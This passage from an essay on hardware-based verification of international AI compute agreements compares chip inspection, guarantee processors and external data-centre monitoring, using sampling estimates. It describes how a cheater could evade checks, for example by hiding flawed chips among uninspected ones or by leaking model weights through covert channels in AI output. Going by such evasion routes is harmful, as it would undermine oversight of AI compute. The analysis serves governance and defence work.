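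A mandate could make the buyer's demand harder to meet. If the H20 had required an operating licence from an American authority, Nvidia could not truthfully have said that nobody could control it remotely. Location verification is easier to defend because a module that only signs replies doesn't need to be able to stop the chip. The seller could publish the module's design, though the buyer would still worry about the rest of the die.

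Aarne and Petrie take such suspicions seriously, and mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. One of their remedies is to give each device two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and lock the device if their outputs don't match. Each processor would then block a backdoor in the other. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures made by different blocs. They think the extra cost would be bearable if it raised the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

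### How much rivals could rely on an inspection

Aarne and Petrie are the most optimistic about overseeing production. They expect that a basic system could grow relatively quickly and could probably provide a very high degree of assurance, given enough time. Their case doesn't require a perfectly secure factory, because a cheater could instead divert finished devices to a secret data centre, tamper with them in a declared one, or stockpile chips that never had the feature. If layers of oversight make corrupting the factory harder than these alternatives, a sensible cheater will choose one of them instead. The main weakness is that a leading-edge foundry would be much harder to open to a rival's staff than a factory that makes only guarantee processors.

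Ilhan and colleagues propose reserving the strictest checks for the most critical chips, which makes good use of scarce laboratory time. Suppose 100,000 of the million accelerators are a faster model for large clusters, and the inspector uses 270 of its 300 examinations on them. If 1,000 of the faster chips are bad, the sample has a 93% chance of including at least one, compared with 26% if the inspector spreads the examinations evenly over the run.

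But if the maker hides the 1,000 bad chips among the other 900,000, the chance falls to 3%. Tiers therefore work only if the less critical chips would be little use for the violation. Sorting identical chips by customer would be a mistake, because a state could buy through the customer that is inspected least.

Ilhan and colleagues hope to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed", but the Pentagon's expert panel denied that anyone could measure assurance. They may be talking about different things. Testers can plant a known kind of alteration and measure how often a laboratory misses it, but no test can measure the chance that a state will invent a new kind.

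*Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the separate concern that a chip made exactly as registered may still be easy to break. Inspection can't fix that, because every chip that matches a weak design will pass. In 2025 the paper judged that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust, partly because leading experts rarely get to attack the chips before sale. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for confidential computing and roots of trust. Earlier, a graduate student using a laptop had broken an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

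Replacing flawed chips with four million new H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion by the paper's estimate. But some products have become harder to hack. Hackers regularly broke the iPhone's start-up protection in the early to mid-2010s, while publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years. According to the paper, existing features may also turn out to be secure enough, and on-chip checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

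Cankaya proposes monitoring the data centre from outside instead of relying on the accelerators. The inspector has some of the recorded work repeated on other machines and compares the results. In the version by Cankaya and colleagues, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported 0.1% of all records. For a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, they estimate that storing a year's output would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

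This avoids the hardest problems of inspecting silicon, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could still hide tens of megabits of data per second in the AI's ordinary output. At 20 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model could leak in less than five days. The system also depends on guards and sensors to ensure no other connection leaves the building, and it doesn't cover undeclared data centres.

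A governance feature stays with the chip, so it could still work in a hidden data centre if nobody had broken or bypassed it. A state that smuggled its chips out of a monitored building would still have to defeat the feature on each one. External monitoring and silicon inspection therefore complement each other, even though their supporters argue for one over the other.

### Domestic rules, treaties and the time available

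Much of the disagreement disappears when a national regulator inspects companies under its own law. The regulator can demand files, question staff, order a recall and impose fines, and the manufacturer probably has more to lose than gain from an elaborate deception. The regulator also doesn't have to convince a hostile government that its laboratory is honest. A modest system of registration, electrical tests and some imaging could be worthwhile even if a determined state could defeat it.

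*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes a similar distinction. For domestic rules and cooperative companies, it suggests adapting the performance counters already in chips, even though firmware can access them. Where more assurance is needed, it recommends a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure. It rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are also the least mature. Its goal is hardware that reveals tampering, which is also the aim of nuclear safeguards, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic.

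For a treaty, the choice of method may depend mostly on how soon the rivals need it. The paper adopts the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for developing the hardware, and adds four years for enough chips to have it. If work started now, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Cankaya wants a system that inspectors can install within weeks or months, using existing parts. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could also start quickly, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that carefully chose and watched the few people involved.

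An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on external monitoring and people, with silicon inspection added later. But postponing all work on the chips would be risky. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a mandate is practical only while a few countries control advanced chip production, and that this period may last no longer than the development work. Manufacturers could start registering chip designs well before the other measures begin. If a manufacturer deposits a chip's design at tape-out, an inspector can still compare the chip with it ten years later.
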